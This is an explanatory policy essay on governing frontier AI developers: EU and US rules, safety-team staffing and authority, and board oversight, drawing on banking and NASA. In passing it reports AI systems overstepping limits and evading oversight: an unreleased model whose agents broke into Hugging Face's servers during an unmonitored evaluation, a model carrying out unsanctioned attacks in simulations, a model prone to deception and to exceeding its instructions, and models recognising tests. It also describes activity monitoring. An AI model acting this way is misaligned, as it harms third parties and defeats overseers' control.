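The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI disclosed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, and contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The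 difference arises partly because the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was hurt.

### Proposals in Congress

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add independent audits to duties much like those in state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and continuing assessments among the bill's requirements, which vary with the size of the developer. The bill grew out of a June draft under which the federal government would license and oversee the auditors (DLA Piper, 2026). OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent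 audits of AI models*.

A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Germer (2026) argues more specifically in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight "begins too late" without truly independent verification and records that companies create as they make decisions. For example, an auditor who asks in December why managers approved a risky test in March needs the reasoning they recorded in March rather than an account they wrote for the audit.

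In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and independent evaluators, in addition to what California and New York require. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require a risk report at least every six months and an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. It would also create a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient one.

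A draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress leaked in October, and it was weaker on this point. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, and the bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the audits were poor, only Congress could fix the problem. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

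Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not reassured, because circulating a bill shows Congress what a company is asking for.

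On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive proposed a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Those evaluators could see decisions as managers make them, which would partly meet Germer's objection. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be shaping the rules to suit itself.

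Stanton (2026) expects the politics of AI rules to change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may still resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### How the rules compare

The table covers only what each rule or proposal requires of a company's organization, as things stood in early December 2026.

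| Rule or proposal | Status | Describe arrangements | Have them | Have adequate ones | Prove that they work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | Whatever the company has promised, plus an anonymous channel | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Yes, "in detail" | Whatever the company has promised | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Yes | Whatever the company has promised, plus an anonymous channel | No | Yearly outside audit of compliance and internal controls |
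| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; Commission can enforce the underlying Act | Yes | Yes, four roles | Yes, "appropriate" to the risk | Reports to the AI Office; outside assurance only "as appropriate" |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yes | A risk-management framework | Outside evaluators would assess practices | Independent audits |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated; under revision | Yes | Security protocols | Outside evaluators would assess practices | Audits by evaluators who certify themselves |
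| Amodei's November plan | Essay | Risk assessments | Not specified | Government could block risky training | Outside testing and evaluators inside the company |

Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law requires safety practices to match the risk. This is a fair criticism of the three states' laws, although Illinois does require outside verification. The EU Code requires practices to match the risk but provides little outside verification. A company first judges its own compliance, and the AI Office may then disagree. No rule in force requires an outside auditor to assess every year whether the safety officer has enough power for the danger at hand.

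### Models that stay inside the company

Many of the legal duties begin when a developer releases a model, but a model can do damage before then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A company may also let an unreleased model write code, run experiments or help train its successor.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A model that only the company's own staff use needs no such report, but the company's framework must still describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that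 it chooses. New York has the same reporting duty, but the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

The phrase "any assessment" is weak because it requires a company to pass on the findings of assessments it has done, but not to do any. A company that has promised regular assessments in its framework must carry them out, while one with a vaguer framework could have little to send. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. The statute also gives the office no power to halt the use of a model it is worried about.

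The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market. One of its recitals exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Signatories to the Code must run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, including during development, but they are required to complete the full risk assessment and report to the AI Office only before placing the model on the market.

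Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research and releases it in September. If the company has made assessments, California should receive two or three summaries before the release. The AI Office would normally get its report in September. That report would be much fuller and would cover how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models. If the company never releases the model, California will continue to receive summaries, but the AI Office may get no report on it. The office might still learn of the model from the report on the company's next product, in which the company must describe any plans to use other AI models in developing that product over the following six months.

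The difference arises because the AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, and a model that nobody outside the company can buy or use hardly counts as a product. SB 53 regulates the developer, so its duties can apply as soon as a model's training starts.

California's incident-reporting duty applies to unreleased models, and its reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved, but most of the incidents it covers require death or injury. The EU Code covers a cyberattack that hurts nobody, but it is less certain that a company would have to report one by a model it never meant to sell. If an unreleased model broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, its developer might not have to report it under either.

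Some of the federal proposals address internal use directly. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft bill has provisions on the risks of automated AI research, and Amodei's plan would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would put a legal checkpoint before the model's most consequential internal use, even if the company never planned to release it.

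## Safety teams: staff, computing power and authority

All of these laws and proposals rely on people inside the company to test its models and judge the results. Neither the EU Code nor the American state laws set a minimum for these people's resources. A stricter legislature could specify the safety team's size, its budget and computing power, or its authority, though each of these requirements is easier to write into law than to make effective.

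| Requirement | What a law could measure | How a company could comply without more safety |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Full-time staff working on misalignment, as a share of technical staff | Reclassify content moderators and reliability engineers |
| Budget | Share of research spending | Book product improvements as safety research |
| Computing power | Share of processor hours used | Count routine filters, or offer the team only idle hours on old chips |
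| Access to unreleased models | Days between a model's first internal use and the safety team's first test | Hand over an early or restricted version |
| Reporting line | Whom the head of safety answers to, and who sets the team's budget | Keep the line on the chart and take the decisions in other meetings |
| Protection from dismissal | Whether the board must approve and explain a removal | Transfer the person or reorganize the team |
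| Stop authority | Who may halt work, how often they have done so, and who overruled them | Appoint someone who will never use the power |

### A third of the research budget

The best-known proposal for a quota comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications at the time were about safety.

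A regulator can enforce a quota for safety spending without understanding the research, and if the quota binds every competitor, no company loses ground by spending more. But it is hard to decide which spending counts, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions and stop inventing facts, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on research, including $150 million on safety, and a law requires it to spend $1 billion on safety. If it already spends another $850 million on this kind of training, it can meet the quota by reclassifying that money as safety spending.

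A narrower definition, limited to research on misalignment, would be harder to game. But like any rule that prescribes the means, it would need constant revision, and it might exclude a promising idea that emerged after the regulator drew up the list. The figure of one third is a judgement about priorities, and nobody has shown that it would improve safety more than a quarter or a half. Requiring companies to publish their spending under a common definition seems easier to defend, and would at least show whether the share was rising or falling.

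### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI voluntarily promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to getting the 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

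Even if the promise had been kept in full, it might have meant little by the end, because it was based on the computing power of 2023. If a company has 100 units when it pledges a fifth of them, and 1,000 units a few years later, the promised 20 units are by then only a fiftieth of the total. A statute could tie the share to what the company uses each quarter. It could also require a log of what the safety team requested and received, which would reveal shortfalls even when the team's total looked generous.

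A quota for safety computing power would still have to specify which uses count. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitor checks the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run needs, so it makes up about 17% of the total (20 of every 120 units). A company that monitored all its work this way could report that a sixth of its computing power went to safety, even if its safety researchers had run no experiments. The monitoring is valuable, but it doesn't replace research into better training, so a sensible quota would count the two separately.

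OpenAI was not running this monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such misjudgments are a problem for any rule that lets a company decide which models are dangerous enough for the safety team to see. An access rule would work better if it covered every model above a certain size, from its first internal use.

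### The break-up of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose work was more immediate than Superalignment's, assessed whether the company's own models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, July 2026) reported that the company had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

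More changes followed at the end of the month. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, which OpenAI denied. According to the Financial Times, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower job on AI that improves itself. OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject but differ on whether a team still exists.

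One reading is that the company gave up independent judgement of catastrophic risk. A named team used to make that judgement, and outsiders could hold it to account. According to The Next Web, senior people inside the teams that ship the product now make it. Leike told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", but Leike used to head another dissolved team and is hardly a neutral observer.

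The opposite reading is that the risk work moved to where it could be more effective. Warnings to a central team can pile up without anyone acting on them. The team's assessors may also know less about a model than the engineers who built it. Many security departments have moved their analysts into engineering teams for this reason.

Finding a hazard takes close knowledge of the system, so it helps for safety analysts to sit with the engineers. Deciding whether the hazard is bad enough to delay a launch is better left to someone who does not gain from the launch. A company can place its analysts in the engineering teams and have someone outside those teams set the analysts' pay and make the final decision about a delay. An executive in charge of both research and safety would not fit the separate risk role in the EU Code.

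In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, after finding that the model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. It paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Somebody at the company could therefore still stop the work, although OpenAI has not said who. The pause came just after the Hugging Face break-in, when caution was easy to justify, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do without a recent incident and with a competitor about to launch.

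A law against dismissing safety staff would probably not have prevented this reorganization, since OpenAI mainly changed who reported to whom. To cover such cases, the law would have to treat a major change to the safety team like a removal, requiring the company to notify the regulator and explain why. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release, but it depends on staff to tell it when a delay is needed.

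### What other companies have written down

Few developers describe a senior safety post in any detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies on whether they provide for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning something similar. The other eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero. Most of the policies also use phrases such as "may consider" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

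These scores measure only what companies have documented. Google DeepMind could have a powerful head of safety whom its policy doesn't mention, and a company that describes such a post in detail could still ignore the person who holds it. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together made the final decisions about releases. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer that October, was also the company's chief science officer, so even the best-documented arrangement gave the job of checking risk to someone with a senior research role.

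The American state laws do not require these companies to disclose how many people work on misalignment. Even if they did, the figures would be hard to compare without a common definition, because one company might count only alignment researchers and another might include everyone who works on content filters.

### Powerful risk officers and bank losses

Banks have had chief risk officers for decades, and researchers have measured whether the powerful ones make a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they worked out how strong the bank's risk management was, using six facts from its public filings:

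- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether the committee met more often than average

A statistical method combined the six measures into one index. The index includes pay as a sign of power, on the theory that a bank pays more to people it listens to.

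They then compared the index with "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between banks) had a tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. This would reduce the sample's average tail risk of 4.7% to about 4.1 to 4.4%. The effect is modest but useful, especially in an industry where large losses can spread between firms. Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

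However, cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint strong officers. In that case, the officer would be a result of the bank's caution, and forcing a reckless bank to hire one would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli find some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the years afterwards and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, so they seem to have kept their old habits.

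The link between risk management and later losses remained when each bank was compared with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference in culture. A second check used the fact that banks of similar size tended to strengthen their risk management together after 1998. The average change among a bank's peers should affect its later losses only by changing its own risk management, so it can stand in for a change the bank did not choose. The link held in this check too. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that shifts in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result, though they admit that this explanation is very hard to separate from an effect of risk management itself.

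The study gives less support for simply requiring a chief risk officer. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, but the financial crisis still happened. Ellul and Yerramilli note that a bank might appoint risk managers without real power "merely to satisfy bank supervisors". In 2009, after the worst of the crisis, fewer than half of the chief risk officers were among their bank's five best-paid people.

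It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the risk officer. When the researchers examined the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with board oversight. Over the longer period, neither measure alone was reliably linked to tail risk when each bank was compared with itself in different years. The combination seems to matter more than any single part, so it is risky for a law to single out one. For example, if a law required high pay for the risk officer, pay would soon stop being a sign of the officer's influence.

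An internal risk officer does not seem to be a substitute for an outside regulator. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) examines a 2018 law that relaxed the oversight of some large American banks. Those banks became riskier and more profitable, even though large banks had all acquired risk officers by then.

An AI safety officer has a harder job than a bank's risk officer, who can add up the bank's mortgage exposure and compare it with a limit. Nobody has an equivalent figure for misalignment, so the safety officer would often have to delay a profitable product based on a disputed judgement, which takes more authority than enforcing a numerical limit.

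### NASA's search for an independent voice

NASA has tried for decades to give engineers that kind of authority. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up following its launch in 1986, the investigating commission called for a safety office with direct authority, its own workforce and independence from the shuttle programme. NASA created the office within months. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the head of the office never received direct authority and that safety work still depended on money from the programmes it was supposed to check. A government audit had pointed out the same weakness in 1990, but NASA did not change the funding.

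By 2002 an outside task force had noticed that NASA still had no independent safety body able to halt a mission. It suggested a launch procedure with "three keys", one held by a safety body that could stop any launch by refusing to turn it. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA told the investigators in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the investigators found that safety staff had stayed silent.

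The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. This body would own the technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, in remarks reported by the journalist Graham Warwick.

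At an AI company, the equivalent of the shuttle programme would be the team that has to ship the next model. The technical authority would control the safety thresholds, and the product team could not relax one without the authority's consent. The power to grant exceptions may matter more than a veto over releases, because a team that holds it can loosen a limit a little each time without ever having to decide whether to stop.

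NASA carried out the recommendation, at least for a while. Its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called it one of the board's most difficult recommendations, according to SpaceNews, and appointed a retired admiral to put it into effect. NASA gave experts "warrants" over particular systems, such as the orbiter, or over engineering disciplines. Their funding came from a central pool, and they did not report to programme managers. On human safety they had the same authority as those managers, and disagreements went to headquarters.

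The arrangement did not last long. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving technical authority into the existing engineering departments. Engineers still had a chain of command separate from the programme managers', but the authority now belonged to the organizations that did much of the programmes' technical work. OpenAI made a similar choice twenty years later, but an important difference is that NASA kept the separate chain of command. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* describes the later system, which has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health.

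In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off its fuel tank again. Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them because he reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. The two officials had an independent voice, and Griffin had to overrule them openly, which is better than silence, but they could not block the launch. *NASA JSC's Head of Engineering Re-Assigned Days Before STS-121 Launch* (Pearlman, 2006) reported that NASA also moved the head of engineering at its Johnson Space Center to another part of the agency days before the launch. Whatever the reason, a rule that protected safety officials only from dismissal would not have covered a transfer.

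The shuttle's safety record after Columbia is only weak evidence that NASA's reorganization reduced the risk. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but the programme had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. The foam repairs and new inspections in orbit may also have contributed more to this record than the reorganization did.

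The same pressures returned with Boeing's Starliner capsule, which lost several thrusters in 2024 while carrying two astronauts to the space station. NASA admitted in February 2026 that its wish to have two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) recounts the investigators' finding that the agency had accepted the risk of thruster failures without resolving their cause. Some staff felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One person compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". NASA eventually brought the capsule home empty, so the cautious side prevailed on the decision that mattered most for the crew. But formal technical authority had not removed the pressure, and NASA's summary of its safety panel's 2025 report still lists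 technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

NASA's experience suggests that a legislature should settle the details the agency left open in 1986, above all who pays the safety staff and who can grant exceptions. It should also put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Available tests can establish so little that an AI company's safety officer who must prove a model is misaligned before delaying it will rarely succeed. The officer needs the power to delay a model when the evidence that it is safe is too weak.

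A law could then require companies to record every use of this power, including each time the chief executive overrules it. The number of stops is a poor target by itself, because an officer who has never stopped anything might be timid or might work at a careful company, and one who wants to look active can halt a few unimportant tests. A regulator would learn more from the overrulings and the reasons for them, and from practice runs in which the officer has to halt a real job. How quickly the staff on duty can act on an alarm depends partly on how alarms are escalated.

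### Hiring people for an unsolved problem

More staff can help even though nobody knows how to prevent misalignment reliably, because much of the work needs no breakthrough. It includes isolating test environments, checking which agents run without a monitor, and reading the transcripts that a monitor flags. A company that is short of people for this work can improve quickly by hiring them. However, OpenAI blamed a misjudgement, not a staff shortage, for its failure to monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face. More researchers might not have prevented that failure, but a rule that monitoring is always on would probably have led someone to catch the attack sooner.

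Research is less predictable than routine testing. Doubling the number of people who look for a better training method raises the chance of finding one, but by an unknown amount. The AI agents tested by Chen and colleagues outdid experienced researchers on well-understood failures, so computing power may now be worth more than people for that work. People are still needed to notice new kinds of failure and to judge whether to trust a fix produced by an AI system. A headcount quota would count a person doing this the same as one who runs routine tests.

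Qualified people are also scarce, at least in the short run. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. If a law required every frontier developer to double its safety staff within a year, much of the hiring would probably just move people between companies in the same way. The companies would also recruit from the government institutes and independent research groups that check their work, which usually cannot match their salaries. The law could then enlarge the companies' safety teams while reducing the number of outsiders able to evaluate them.

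Even with a strong legal position, an independent authority is of little use if its members no longer understand the system well enough to challenge the people who run it. NASA lost expertise in the 1990s, when it handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor and experienced engineers left for other jobs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that less experienced people filled the gaps and that the agency came to depend on the contractor to find its own problems. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports a similar warning from the agency's safety panel about recent budget cuts, which will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960.

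A staffing rule would work better if it were phased in over several years, came with public money for training, and let companies count people they had retrained from other fields. Safety teams can be granted powers sooner, because a company doesn't have to hire anyone to give its existing head of safety a separate budget, early access to every model and the right to halt a test.

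## Board oversight of AI risk

A chief executive can overrule even a head of safety who has a separate budget and the right to halt a test, as NASA's administrator overruled its safety officials in 2006. A company's board can overrule the chief executive. Most directors are outsiders with other jobs, who meet several times a year to appoint top managers, approve major decisions and check how the business is doing. Few of them could judge a training method, so their influence over a technical hazard depends heavily on what other people tell them.

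### What directors can do about a technical hazard

A board's mildest option is to require reports. It might ask for a report on every case in which a model left its test environment, and on the share of the company's AI agents that run without a monitor. The reports have to arrive before the decisions they bear on, and they are more useful if the manager who wants to launch the model doesn't control their contents. Without such reports, a board can miss even a major product launch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

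Directors can also ask managers for more information, but they need to know what to ask. Suppose managers report that a new model behaved well in 99% of misalignment tests. A director who knows that models can recognize tests will ask how often the model showed signs of recognizing one, and whether it behaved worse when it showed none. A director without that knowledge will probably accept the 99% figure. A board therefore needs at least one member with technical expertise, and preferably staff who can investigate managers' answers.

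Setting limits in advance demands less of directors in a crisis. A board could decide in January that no model may have internet access during a hacking test unless a monitor is running. If a team wants to skip the monitor in June to meet a deadline, it must ask the board for an exception. This works only if somebody reports breaches and managers cannot grant exceptions themselves.

A board can delay or stop a release only if it has clear authority, enough time and members who would not lose money from the delay. If directors first see the test results on the Thursday before a Monday launch, refusing means cancelling a launch that hundreds of people have prepared. A committee that sees early results two months before the launch can ask for changes with much less disruption.

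The most drastic step is to replace the executives. OpenAI's board tried this in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model. But it shows that a board with full legal power to dismiss a chief executive may still have to reverse the decision.

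Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, sets a legal minimum for board oversight. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious risks, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The minimum is low because a shareholder has to show bad faith. Directors who receive a quarterly report on misalignment and then make a poor decision are very unlikely to be liable. Courts have also been more willing to apply the duty when a company broke the law than when a business risk turned out badly. California's SB 53 may therefore strengthen the duty slightly for AI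 companies, since it makes breaking a published safety framework illegal. Any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has accepted much more specific duties than these. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

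The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the central role to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its main terms are:

- The committee oversees and reviews how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models.
- It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
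- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

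*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists largely the same commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

OpenAI's committee can block a model that passes every test in the company's framework. It doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, and could act because its members distrust the tests, for example. This power to go beyond the company's thresholds is unusually strong, since SB 53 only holds a developer to its own framework.

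The rule about the mission is harder to assess. It removes one bad reason for releasing a model, the wish to please investors, but it sets no standard for how cautious directors should be. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. A director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model sooner could approve a risky release without thinking about profit.

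The text also has a gap in how information reaches the committee. It entitles the chair to whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else the board receives on safety. If managers never tell the company's board about an incident, this clause doesn't oblige them to tell the chair. Another clause lets the nonprofit call on the company's staff and technology, but the committee first has to know there is something to ask about.

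It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends beyond releases. "Halting the release" is the most severe measure the memorandum names, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, when no release was proposed. The approval right might cover such tests, since it applies to actions "relating to safety and security", but that depends on a contract and a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which is public.

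The attorneys general can enforce the agreement, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The attorneys general can also hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review certain major transactions, such as a change in who controls the company. If California wanted an expert opinion on whether the committee should have blocked a model, OpenAI would not have to pay for it under this clause.

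### Two formal requests for delay

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes him as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." Kolter said the committee had also delayed models in many other cases by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

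These requests affected when models came out, so the committee has had some practical influence. But Kolter did not say enough for outsiders to judge how much the delays achieved. Waiting a week for a missing test report and waiting two months while researchers retrain a deceptive model would both count as a delay. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it had only asked for delays that caused them little inconvenience.

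Later decisions are harder to interpret. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), the committee has the final decision on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. The committee may have known about this tendency and judged the safeguards good enough, or it may have approved the model without knowing, in which case the tests it saw limited how useful its veto could be.

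On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

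This decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, which was about to hold its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives the company credit but does not mention the committee, so managers may have made the decision before directors had to. That would be a good sign about OpenAI's safety staff but little evidence about its board. Even an excellent board can restrain only its own company, and Jackson argues that no private company should make such decisions alone, because a competitor may release its own model first.

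### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers from two advocacy groups wrote it. They had regarded the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so they are not neutral. But most of their doubts rest on claims that OpenAI could easily disprove by publishing more.

The committee may lack the time and staff to oversee the company. Its members are part-time board members, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them with oversight. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit is supposed to be able to stop a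 release.

A few directors with other jobs can read the company's summary of its tests and ask questions at a meeting. With four engineers of their own, they could also rerun a suspicious test, read the transcripts behind an average and talk to the people who wrote the report. The memorandum already requires the company to lend the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee has no staff, the directors are therefore partly responsible.

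The overlap between the boards is harder to fix. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review marking one year since the agreement, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also serve on the company's board. Most of those voting on whether to remove the company's directors would therefore be voting on their own removal. Because only two nonprofit directors are not on the company's board, any five-member committee of nonprofit directors must have a majority who serve on both. The safety committee did become more independent in 2024. When Kolter joined that August, according to OpenAI's announcement, Altman was still on the committee, reviewing the safety of his own company. Altman left the following month.

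Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and an outside lawyer. The training may help a director who is unsure which role applies, but it does little about a director's other interests. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined the boards in July, with a stock market listing possible in 2027. Not For Private Gain notes that both run companies that are large enough customers to appear on OpenAI's website. Customers may want new models quickly, though not necessarily unsafe ones.

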